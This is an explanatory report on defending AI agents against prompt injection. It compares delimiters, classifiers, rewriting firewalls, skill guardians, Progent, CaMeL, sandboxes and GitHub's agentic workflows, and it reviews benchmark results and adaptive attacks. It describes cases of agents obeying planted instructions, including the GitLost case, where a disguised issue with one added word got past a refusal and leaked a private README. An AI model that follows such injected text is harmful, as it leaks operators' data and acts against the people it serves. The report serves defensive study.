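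Removing a skill from a repository does not delete the copies that people have already installed or those in other repositories. Attackers can also upload the same skill again under another name, as Snyk observed on ClawHub. An operator who installed a skill the day before its removal may keep running it unless the agent's software regularly checks for withdrawn skills.

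## Screening content as the agent reads it

No registry checks the emails, web pages and bug reports that an agent reads while it works. The host receives all this text before the model does, so a filter there can screen every source, including malicious servers and providers such as Sentry that leave the filtering to others.

The host can mark the text as untrusted, block items that look like attacks, or have another model rewrite them. The company that builds the agent's model can also train it to ignore instructions in such text.

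Two studies tested several of these defences side by side. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) used the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark in which agents do long command-line jobs, such as fixing or deploying software, and encounter attacks in files, file names and terminal output. The study compared defences using five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which unprotected agents were especially vulnerable.

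The table shows how often single attempts succeeded. The attacks were not adapted to the defences.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed with no attack | INFUSE: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 58.2% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 41.7% | 71.7% | 25.7% |
| Operator's request repeated | 27.8% | 85.5% | — |
| Warning in the prompt | — | — | 14.3% |
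| Classifier | 8.0% | 41.5% | 43.8% and 44.0% (two classifiers) |
| Paraphrasing | — | — | 41.9% |
| Rewriting to remove instructions | 0% | 74.1% | — |

The two tests differ in their models, tasks and attacks, so the AgentDojo and INFUSE figures in a row are not comparable.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking puts delimiters around a tool's response without changing the text. In INFUSE, the delimiters also name the type of content, such as file contents. Marking needs no second model, so it adds almost no delay.

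Marking may still make the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed fewer tasks with marking even when there was no attack. In INFUSE, marking lowered task completion by 18.3 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. The agents had all the information they needed, so the marks probably changed how the models used it.

A warning in the prompt against following injected instructions gave the best result in INFUSE, and it is an equally simple measure. With the warning, task completion rose by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B, so an operator needs to test it on the model they plan to use. Both measures leave the malicious text in the context and depend on the model to disregard it.

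### Classifying and blocking

A classifier takes the text and returns a result, usually a score for how likely the text is to contain an attack. If the score is too high, the host withholds the text from the agent. A small classifier is fast, but when it flags a bug report, the agent doesn't get the description of the bug either.

Screening can severely reduce an agent's ability to complete its tasks. On AgentDojo, a classifier built to detect injections cut attack success to 8.0% but also halved the share of tasks the agent completed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tested it on τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, where 56.1% of single attack attempts succeeded against unprotected GPT-4o. The classifier stopped every attack, but even with no attack under way, the agent's task completion fell from 51.7% to 6.9%, so the attacks may have failed partly because the agent could do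 so little.

The two classifiers in INFUSE, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, missed most attacks. They were built to catch unsafe conversation, and a planted line in a settings file looks very different.

Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested a commercial content filter with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The filter reacted in only one of the nine tests aimed at it and did not change either agent's score. It also broke a scanner that the operator had set up to check new skills, by flagging the scanner's instructions as an injection and blocking them. This false alarm is easy to understand, since a security tool's instructions tell an agent what to do and mention attacks. Gore eventually switched the filter off outside the filter's own tests. Nine tests of one product are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

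### Rewriting the text

Rewriting keeps the useful part of a suspicious item. Bhagwatkar and colleagues put two filters, which they call firewalls, between the agent and its tools. Both are language models that follow a fixed prompt:

- The Sanitizer receives the operator's task and a tool's response. It returns a new version of the response without anything that looks like a malicious instruction, and the agent never receives the original.
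- The Minimizer works in the other direction. It receives the operator's task, the tool's description and the agent's request, and it removes private information that the tool does not need.

The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack in AgentDojo, with one attempt per test. It also raised task completion during attacks from 50.0% to 69.2%. With the Minimizer alone, 18.2% of attacks succeeded. Using both was worse than using only the Sanitizer because the Minimizer sometimes removed details that the tool needed, which lowered task completion without an attack to 58.4%.

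The Sanitizer itself reduced that figure from 83.0% to 74.1%. The researchers examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer on. In two, the Sanitizer had deleted information the agent needed. In the other seven, the information was still there and the agent made a mistake, so the researchers do not count those failures against the Sanitizer. But the agent also makes mistakes without the Sanitizer, so ordinary mistakes would not explain a drop. The rewritten text may have been harder to use, or the drop may be partly chance, since each figure has a margin of error of more than five points.

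Rewriting also takes time, because a language model has to process every response before the agent can continue. With the Sanitizer, the system generated 2.67 times as much text as the agent did alone. Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so most of this work achieves nothing.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, reduce the waste by rewriting only when a tool's response seems to have taken control. Their system waits until the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as sending a message. A smaller model then estimates how much each part of the context contributed to that choice:

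influence of a part = log P(action | whole context) − log P(action | context without that part)

Suppose the agent proposes sending an email, and the probability of that action is 0.6 given the whole context. Without the operator's request it would be 0.5, and without one web page it would be 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the request's influence is 0.18 and the page's is 4.09. Because the page has more influence than the request, the system rewrites the page, deletes the agent's reasoning from after it read the page, and has the agent choose again.

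Kim and colleagues tested this on 115 online-shop tasks with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. The attacker was a language model that could read the conversation and tailor its text accordingly. The attack success rate, counting each task once however often the attacker changed the text, fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. When there was no attack, the protected agent took 1.38 times as long as the unprotected one and completed 71.0% of tasks, compared with 73.6%. A classifier called PiGuard was faster and let through 5.6% of attacks, but task completion fell to 55.1%.

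The attacker in this test adapted to the conversation but had not studied the defence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the method could spread an instruction over several items, so that no single item has much influence. The system also does nothing until the agent proposes a sensitive action, so a product description that only changes the agent's recommendation, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, would not trigger a check.

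### Training the model to ignore instructions

Training leaves the text that the model reads unchanged. The developer trains the model on examples in which a document or tool response contains a planted instruction, and rewards it for continuing with the original task. Many developers aim for an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. This protection adds no delay and loses no content. But as Bhagwatkar and colleagues note, training takes considerable resources and may be impossible for outsiders when a company keeps its model closed.

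INFUSE measured how well 19 models resist attacks on their own. Single attempts succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and newer or larger models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-5 was hijacked in 26.3% of attempts, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the job and carried it out along with the real work. It completed the operator's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, so an operator who checked only the result would usually have found nothing wrong. It is hard to train agents not to make this mistake, because they have to follow many instructions they find in files, such as the commands in a project's installation guide.

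A model's resistance to attacks also depends on the software around it. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test program and tried each once more with the same model in Claude Code or Codex. Of the 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) worked again. Better protection in those products may explain part of the drop, but some of the attacks would have failed on a second try in the test program too.

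### A guardian for skills

Training a model to distrust what it reads is less useful for skills, because the agent has to follow a skill's instructions. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (June 2026), Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues tested a guardian, a second language model that reads skill files and passes on a cleaned version. The static guardian rewrites every skill before the session starts. The dynamic guardian runs as an MCP server, and the agent has to request a skill's contents from it each time it reads one.

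The researchers combined 48 malicious instructions with ordinary tasks to make 139 tests. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, with one attempt per test:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| General security policy of 48 rules in the system prompt | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Warning that names the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Dynamic guardian | 12.9% | 82.8% |
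| Static guardian | 7.2% | 87.0% |

The warning in the third row told the agent to resist the attacker's instruction, but no real operator could write it because it requires knowing the attack in advance. Even so, it protected the agent less than a guardian that removed the instruction without that knowledge.

With two other models, both guardians reduced the attack success rate to 5.0% or less, but the agents' task completion rate fell by four to seven percentage points. The static guardian adds no delay during the session, but it can damage complicated skills. It merged each skill's supporting documents into one main file, and a skill for making presentations lost about half its content. The dynamic guardian does not change the original files, but the agent has to wait for every answer.

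The dynamic guardian was weakest when the agent asked for everything at once. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of sessions with a single exchange between agent and guardian, and in 3% of those with three or more. When the agent requests a skill's complete documentation, the guardian tends to pass on long passages, which can include a well-hidden instruction. Short skills were also risky, because the malicious sentence makes up more of the text and the guardian has less legitimate material to compare it with.

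Like a registry, the guardian has difficulty distinguishing a skill's legitimate commands from malicious ones because it has no information about the user's task.

### Weak benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped every attack on AgentDojo and concluded that the existing benchmarks were too easy. Many of the test attacks rely on fixed phrases or special tags that a language model easily recognises and that real attackers have no reason to keep using.

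The benchmarks also had scoring errors. In some AgentDojo tasks, the attack replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. Another task asked the agent to send someone a summary, and was marked as failed if that person received any additional message. After the researchers corrected such errors, the share of tasks that an unprotected agent completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

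Agent Security Bench, another common test, gave the agent the attacker's tools whether or not it had selected them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the success rate of single attack attempts fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The benchmark also gave full marks for usefulness to any agent that called the right tools, so a model could get a perfect score by calling every tool. Errors like these can make a defence look better or worse than it is, and a developer comparing products would have trouble telling which.

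### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* showed in 2025 that an automated search could nearly always get past delimiters that had stopped a benchmark's fixed attacks. Later tests used similar attacks against rewriting, which failed less often than delimiters but still a good deal of the time.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked their own Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, moving to the next stage only if the last one failed. The standard attack never succeeded. The second stage used seven templates that disguise the instruction as trustworthy background information, sometimes next to an obvious fake attack for the filter to remove. This raised the total success rate to 12.5%. In the third stage, a language model that knew about the defence revised its attack over ten rounds, using feedback from each failure, which raised the total to 30.0%.

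The same sequence beat a rival defence in 72.0% of all cases by the end of the second stage, and in 75.5% overall. That defence uses a language model to find the injection and then deletes the matching words, so an instruction that the model does not recognise stays in. The Sanitizer rewrites the whole response, which can remove even an unrecognised instruction if it is irrelevant to the task. Ten rounds is a small number for an automated attacker, though, and more would probably have raised the 30%.

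Rewording also weakened the skill guardians. Fujinuma and colleagues had a language model search for new ways to present the same malicious instructions, and translated skills into Spanish and Japanese. They then tested 43 combinations of task and attack on which the new wordings had worked especially well. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least two of three runs.

| Defence | Original wording | Any of six wordings |
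|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 81.4% |
| Static guardian | 9.3% | 39.5% |
| Dynamic guardian | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The static guardian had done better in the main test, but rewording worsened its results much more than the dynamic guardian's. But with the dynamic guardian, the agent completed fewer of these tasks in their original wording, 39.5% compared with 58.1% with no guardian.

The search for new wordings ran for 50 rounds against an agent with no guardian. An attacker who practised against the guardian could therefore do better than 18.6%. An attacker could realistically do this if the guardian is a published prompt running on a model anyone can rent.

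People are also good at finding attacks that work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 public competition in which contestants produced more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. They beat all 13 models, some of which already had defences.

### How well current models resist

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on the agent's job. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. An attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

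Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding for Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker was adaptive and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, had the best score so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

Tests can change from one system card to the next, so an operator can't reliably read their figures as a trend. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and replaced it with Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

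In OpenAI's results, models resist attacks typed by the user (direct attacks) more often than attacks in content the agent reads (indirect attacks). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described this gap in August. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports October results in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so it failed almost 300 times as often against indirect attacks. A 2.87% failure rate would be much better if each attacker had 200 attempts than if each had one, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which was the case.

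The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which tests long office tasks, is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the comparison. If the claim is right, a perfect score on other benchmarks may reflect weak tests as much as a strong model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues made the same complaint about older benchmarks.

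An operator can use all of these defences except training without a provider's help. The same Sanitizer can process a stranger's GitHub issue, a fake Sentry report and the output of a malicious server. But each defence responds to the wording of the text, which the attacker chooses. GitHub's integrity filter can withhold every issue by an unknown author, whatever it contains, while a classifier or a trained model stops only some attacks. Even a low failure rate gives a persistent attacker a good chance of eventually getting through, so an operator has to plan for an agent that has read a malicious instruction and is about to follow it.

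## Limiting what the agent can do after it has read

A deceived model can't do harm without tools and credentials. Defences at the point of action are designed for the possibility that the model is already following an attacker, so ordinary software outside the model makes the final decision on each action. Security engineers call such software a reference monitor, and GitHub's integrity filter contains one. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. A second language model that checks the first one's actions is far too large to verify, and an attacker may be able to deceive it as well.

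### Narrow permissions

An operator can start by giving the agent only the access its job needs, a principle called least privilege. This often means choosing the right access token. GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs, gives each job a built-in token that works only in the job's own repository. GitHub's *Token Reference* describes two ways to get wider access. The operator can store a personal access token, which acts for that person's account, or set up a GitHub App, a registered program with its own permissions. An app's tokens cover only the current repository unless the operator lists others, and GitHub revokes them when the job ends. A personal token can stay valid long after the job, which gives a thief more time to use it.

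GitHub has made narrower access options easier to choose. In June, its *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that GitHub's automated agents could run on the built-in token. Smith's *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* (2026) reports that apps gained narrower permissions in October.

Least privilege works best for an agent with one fixed job. The operator in the 2025 attack used Claude Desktop as a general assistant and might have wanted it to use any of the repositories on a given day. A token that gives access to all of them is convenient, and few people will choose a narrower one before every conversation.

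### One repository per session

A rule that acts during the session spares the operator that choice. Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session, and Arif Playbook's *Github MCP Attacks* puts this first in its list of fixes. Here is the rule in pseudocode, with a check added for searches and other calls that do not name a single repository:

```
when a session starts:
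    allowed_repo = none

before each GitHub tool call:
    if the call does not name exactly one repository:
        refuse the call
    else:
        target = the owner and name of that repository
        if allowed_repo is none:
            allowed_repo = target
        if target = allowed_repo:
            run the call
        else:
            refuse the call
```

In the 2025 attack, the rule would have worked as follows:

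| Call | Repository | allowed_repo before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the open issues | Pacman (public) | none | Runs, and sets allowed_repo to Pacman |
| Read the attacker's issue | Pacman (public) | Pacman | Runs |
| Read a file | A private repository | Pacman | Refused |
| Open a pull request | Pacman (public) | Pacman | Runs, with nothing from the private repositories to include |

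The attacker cannot get around the rule by rewording the issue, because the rule compares only repository names. The attacker may still mislead the agent, and in the case shown in the last row, the agent may open a pointless pull request.

The rule's narrow scope leaves gaps. It covers only GitHub, so an agent that can also read the operator's email could put private messages in the pull request. It also resets with each session. If the agent saves notes between sessions, those notes could carry an instruction from a public issue into a later session on a private repository.

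### Rules written for each task

Progent, an open-source system published in 2025, makes rules more specific to the job. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks the name and arguments of every call. A language model writes the rules from the operator's request, and ordinary code applies them. The same model can revise the rules as results come back from the tools, because a job sometimes needs an action that nobody foresaw. Those results may contain an attacker's text, which could influence the revised rules.

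Progent's developers reported that it reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks, which were fixed in advance, from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes the rules, with GPT-4o, and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They took eight AgentDojo tasks from each of three areas, combined them with all of that area's attacks and ran everything three times. Hoping the rule-writing model would permit the harmful action, they designed an adaptive attack that presented it as a routine step the operator had already authorised.

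| Area | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent, standard attack | Attack success: Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack: no defence | Tasks completed under standard attack: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
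| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers suspect that disguising the order as routine made it less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to obey. The low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They used one handwritten attack template, while the automated searches that defeated delimiters tried many wordings. They also did not test an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit, which they name as the next experiment. Their company, LaunchSafe, is building products on this kind of defence.

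A rate of 0% can mean that a test is broken, for example because the malicious text never reached the model. The researchers checked this for the workspace tasks. In a representative run, the agent received the text and ignored it, and the agent could achieve three of the six attack goals when asked directly. The 0% rate was therefore valid. Progent had no successful attacks to prevent on these tasks, but it still halved the share of tasks completed.

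On the Slack tasks, Progent more than halved the share of tasks the agent completed, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent got less done. The banking results are more encouraging, because successful attacks fell by nine tenths without reducing task completion. A stronger model might write rules that block less of the agent's work. Progent would still be expensive to run, because the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

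### Planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues removed the attacker's influence over the plan itself in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. Suppose an operator asks an agent to send a contract to the address given in a client's latest message. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model receives the request and the list of tools, but no third-party text. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts an address, fetches the contract and sends it.
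2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores what the tools return. The planning model never receives the contents.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the message to a second model that has no tools. That model can return only an email address.
4. The interpreter marks every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call it checks these marks against the operator's policies. If they conflict, it refuses the call or asks the operator.

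Instructions hidden in the message cannot add a step, because the program existed before any model read the message. They can still corrupt a value. For example, they might get the second model to return the attacker's address. The check in step 4 guards against this. The contract's mark does not list that address as a permitted reader, so the interpreter stops the email. It would also stop an email to a client's genuine new address until the operator approved it.

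CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It processed 2.82 times as much text as the undefended agent and generated 2.73 times as much. Developers have to rebuild an agent around CaMeL's interpreter, while Progent can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent.

The method suits jobs whose steps are clear in advance. If the operator in the 2025 attack had asked for a summary of the open issues, the program would have contained no step that read private files. But if the operator had asked for fixes to whatever the issues described, the steps would have depended on text the planning model is not allowed to read. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that must add a meeting to the calendar if the sender of an email asks for one. They consider such tasks the deepest open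 problem for these defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an operator can make safe.

CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. Suppose a program requests a public web page only if a private figure exceeds a limit. The page's owner can infer something about the figure from whether the request arrives, even though the program never sends the figure. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system.

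### Sandboxes and network limits

Checks on tool calls are least informative when the tool is a terminal, because one approved call can start a program that opens hundreds of files and connects to any website without making another tool call. The operating system handles all of these actions, so it can enforce limits whatever program the agent starts. The kernel-layer study mentioned earlier argues for control at this level.

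GitHub (2026) released local sandboxes for its Copilot assistant in October. The sandboxes limit which files an agent's commands can read or change, which networks they can reach and whether they can use stored GitHub credentials. A Microsoft component translates one policy into the native controls of Windows, macOS or Linux. An organisation can make the sandbox compulsory and prevent its developers from weakening the policy.

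Such a sandbox would help against the attack that used fake Sentry error reports, in which a coding agent ran the attacker's software on a developer's machine. The software might still run, but it would find no passwords in the folders it could open, and it could send data only to approved sites. How much this helps depends on which sites are approved. Coding agents usually need a package site such as npm, where anyone can publish software, and often GitHub, where anyone can read a public comment.

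### How GitHub contains its own agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows combine most of these controls. The operator writes a file that describes a job in plain English and sets its permissions, and a compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions job. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the product left preview on 28 October 2026 and is open to every repository on github.com.

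Ordinary GitHub Actions jobs are a poor place for an agent that strangers can influence. Everything in a job shares one virtual machine, and tokens sit in settings and files that every process there can read. An agent with a terminal could find a token and post it in a public comment. GitHub's *Under the hood* starts from the assumption that the agent will try to read and write things it should not. Together with GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it describes the following sequence:

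1. The workflow cleans the text that triggered it. It turns HTML tags into harmless text, replaces links to unapproved sites with the word "redacted" and cuts off very long input.
2. The agent starts in its own container, an isolated environment, with permission to read from GitHub but not to write. A firewall limits its internet traffic to approved sites.
3. Separate containers hold the credentials. One forwards the agent's requests to the language model and adds the key. A gateway starts the MCP servers and keeps their tokens.
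4. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it hands the text to a component called safe outputs, which stores it. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
5. After the agent has finished, fixed checks compare the stored writes with the operator's settings. The operator can allow comments but not pull requests, for example, or at most three pull requests per run. The checks also remove secrets and unwanted links.
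6. A second AI agent, with instructions to look for threats, examines the stored writes and passes or fails the run.
7. If the run passes, another job with only the necessary write permission publishes the result.

Programming work requires compilers and other software that the virtual machine already has, and copying all of it into the container would have been wasteful. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones to keep tokens away from it. A hijacked agent cannot steal the language model's key, but it can still send requests through the component that holds the key.

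Staging lets GitHub check all of the agent's proposed output together, when the agent can no longer react. It also sharply limits what a hijacked agent can destroy, since it cannot delete a file without write permission. Data theft is harder to catch, because the fixed checks can recognise a token but cannot tell that an ordinary paragraph is private.

These protections also depend on the operator's settings. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that they do not cover write permissions the operator grants directly or custom jobs the operator adds. In the default strict mode, the compiler rejects any workflow that requests write permission for the agent.

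### GitLost

In the GitLost attack of July 2026, a public issue led one of these workflows to publish the contents of a private repository. Levi, a researcher at the security company Noma, set up the workflow to start whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent then read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

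The attacker's GitHub issue looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting, with a list of questions, including one about a file in a private repository. GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched README files from a public and a private repository, and the workflow posted both in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), no person approved the reply. The repositories belonged to Noma, and the private file held nothing valuable.

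Most of the architecture did nothing to stop this attack. The agent needed no secrets and did not have to write to the private repository. The data left in a single GitHub comment of a kind the operator had permitted, and the firewall has to allow GitHub. The README contained no token for the checks to remove.

A model's judgement was the only defence, and the one added word mentioned earlier was enough to change it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot had refused the same request without the extra word, which made the request look like part of an existing task. The workflow file that Levi published lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, so it is unclear which model's refusal the word overcame.

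### Was the product or its configuration at fault?

The attack needed three permissions, none of which an agent gets unless an operator sets it up:

| What the attack needed | Setting in Noma's test | What GitHub provides by default |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text reaches the agent | The workflow starts when someone assigns an issue, and the agent reads it | The operator chooses the trigger |
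| The agent can read a private repository elsewhere | An extra token covers other repositories | The agent can read the current repository and public ones |
| The agent's reply becomes public | The workflow may post a comment | The operator chooses the permitted kinds of write |

Without the second permission, the agent could not have opened the private file, however the attacker phrased the request. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* states that an operator "must configure additional authorization", in this case an extra token, before an agent can read other private repositories. Several developers objected on Levi's demonstration issue that Noma had created a broad token, given it to an agent that answers the public and then called the result a vulnerability in GitHub.

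Levi, quoted in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, attributes the flaw to a mismatch between where an agent's permissions live and where its inputs come from. This is compatible with the developers' objection, since the operator creates the mismatch. A researcher also has to set up the dangerous conditions to demonstrate them, so the test shows what happens when an organisation makes this mistake, but not how many organisations have made it.

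GitHub's design makes the mistake easy to overlook, however. According to ipenewsletter, the extra access came from a token stored under the name GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN. Workflows automatically use a token with this name if they have no more specific one, according to the Token Reference. The published workflow file listed only read permission and did not mention the token, so a reviewer would have had no sign that the agent could open private repositories elsewhere. An operator who stores the token for one workflow might also unknowingly widen the access of another in the same repository.

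A second default helped the attacker. The allowed-repos setting limits which repositories an agent can read, but if the operator leaves it out, GitHub uses the value "all", which lets the agent read every repository the token can open. The value "current" would have confined the agent to the public repository and stopped GitLost. It has much the same effect as Invariant's rule, except that the operator fixes the repository before the job starts.

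On this evidence, the configuration caused the leak, and GitHub's product made the configuration more dangerous than it looked. GitHub could reduce the danger by changing the default to "current" and showing the effective token in the compiled workflow. Noma proposed a smaller change, a note in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. At the time of the disclosure, GitHub had not added the note or answered The Register's questions, according to The Next Web's account of Levi's findings. In March, GitHub had promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private, which address the problem more directly.

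### Human approval

A person could have stopped GitLost by reading the comment before it was posted. Staged writes suit this kind of review because the reviewer can judge one finished comment instead of a series of tool calls. But the comment alone may not be enough to judge by. A maintainer who saw a short README under a sales executive's question might not have known that the file came from a private repository. A useful approval request would have to show where the text came from and who would be able to read the comment.

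CaMeL and some similar systems also ask the operator to decide when their rules cannot settle a case. Narisetty and colleagues warn that attackers can then target the operator's judgement, and that repeated requests tire people. They propose recording how often a defence asks for approval, alongside its attack success rate. Otherwise, in a test where the person approving requests never makes a mistake, a system could get an excellent score by passing every difficult decision to that person.

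Attacks are rare enough to make reviewers careless. If an operator receives 40 approval requests a day and one in 2,000 is malicious, a malicious request arrives every 50 days on average, and by then the operator may be approving requests out of habit. Rules that settle the clear cases automatically can reduce the number of requests. For example, an operator might let an agent comment freely when it has read only public material, but require approval for a public comment once it has opened a private file.

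### Harm within the granted permissions

A monitor can block a forbidden action, but it has no basis for blocking a permitted one that serves the attacker. For example, an agent with permission to close bug reports can close the wrong ones, and an agent that may pay approved suppliers can pay a false invoice if the attacker is one of them. Tighter limits on the size and number of actions reduce the damage, which is why GitHub caps pull requests per run, but the first few actions still go through.

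These defences do not stop an agent from giving wrong answers. A poisoned document can lead it to write a misleading summary without any tool call for a monitor to examine, and CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this case. The same applies to the shopping assistant that Wang and colleagues studied, which steered users towards a product in ordinary conversation. Anyone who acts on such advice carries out the attacker's plan with their own full authority.

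Someone also has to set the rules, and can get any of them wrong. CaMeL needs policies about who may receive which data, and GitHub's workflows need rules for tokens, approved sites and permitted writes. In FIDES, another system that labels data, a source stays trusted if the developer forgets to label it. Most of these systems also trust whatever the operator types, so an operator who pastes a stranger's text into a request gives it the operator's authority. Progent has a model write the rules, and in the June test the agent then completed two fifths fewer tasks.

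## How well patching works for ordinary flaws in agent software

Developers can fix ordinary programming mistakes in the MCP servers, clients and libraries that agents rely on, but no patch can fully prevent prompt injection.

Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to files, contained several ordinary flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes two of them. First, the server's tools for comparing versions and switching between them passed the model's arguments to Git unchecked, so a crafted argument could run an attacker's command on the server's machine. Second, the server incorrectly checked paths against a setting meant to confine it to one repository, so a crafted path could lead to a different repository.

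An attacker could exploit the first flaw without access to the server by planting text in something the agent read, which could lead the model to supply the crafted argument. Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.12.17. An updated server should refuse the argument even when an attacker has fooled the model, so a patch can stop some attacks that get past every filter.

### The patch cycle

A flaw of this kind normally goes through five steps:

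1. Someone finds it.
2. The finder reports it, usually in private, to whoever maintains the software.
3. The maintainer changes the code.
4. The maintainer publishes a new version, often with an advisory and a CVE that list the affected versions.
5. Operators install the new version.

Patching works only when there is a specific mistake in the code to fix, and the 2025 GitHub attack did not depend on one. Someone also has to be responsible for the code and agree that it needs fixing. This is not always the case, as a dispute over the commands that start local MCP servers shows. Operators have to learn about the new version, install it, and be able to tell from the version number whether their copy is safe.

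Even specialists can misreport which versions of a program a flaw affects. A paper by He and colleagues describes a flaw in the TypeScript kit for building MCP software that let an attacker stall a server with a crafted template. It lists 1.25.1 as both the last vulnerable version and the version with the fix. An operator who runs 1.25.1 would have to check the kit's own advisory.

### Hosted services and installed software

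A provider that hosts a server can protect every customer at once by installing a fix there. GitHub could do this on its hosted server for the lockdown flaw, CVE-2026-48529, but anyone running a separate copy for several users had to install version 1.1.2.

Hosting also makes a rug pull easier for a malicious provider. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCPGuard* that MCP did not require versions to be signed, changes to be audited or updates to be verified.

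Operators of installed software have to install each fix themselves, and a flaw in a shared library adds a step before that. The TypeScript kit once shipped without protection against DNS rebinding, which lets a malicious web page send requests to a server on the visitor's own machine. Version 1.24.0 turned the protection on. Developers who had built servers with the kit then had to adopt that version and publish their own updates before operators could install them. One fix could eventually protect many projects, but a server's users stayed exposed if its developer ignored the fix.

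### Two collections of MCP flaws

In July 2026, Shi and colleagues published a study of 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. They took 35 from the US government's vulnerability database and found the other 18 in GitHub issues.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Run a system command | 27 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 9 |
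| Unauthorised access | Use functions without proper permission | 6 |
| DNS rebinding | Send requests from a malicious web page | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch from an internal address | 3 |
| Code injection | Run program code | 2 |
| SQL injection | Run a database command | 2 |

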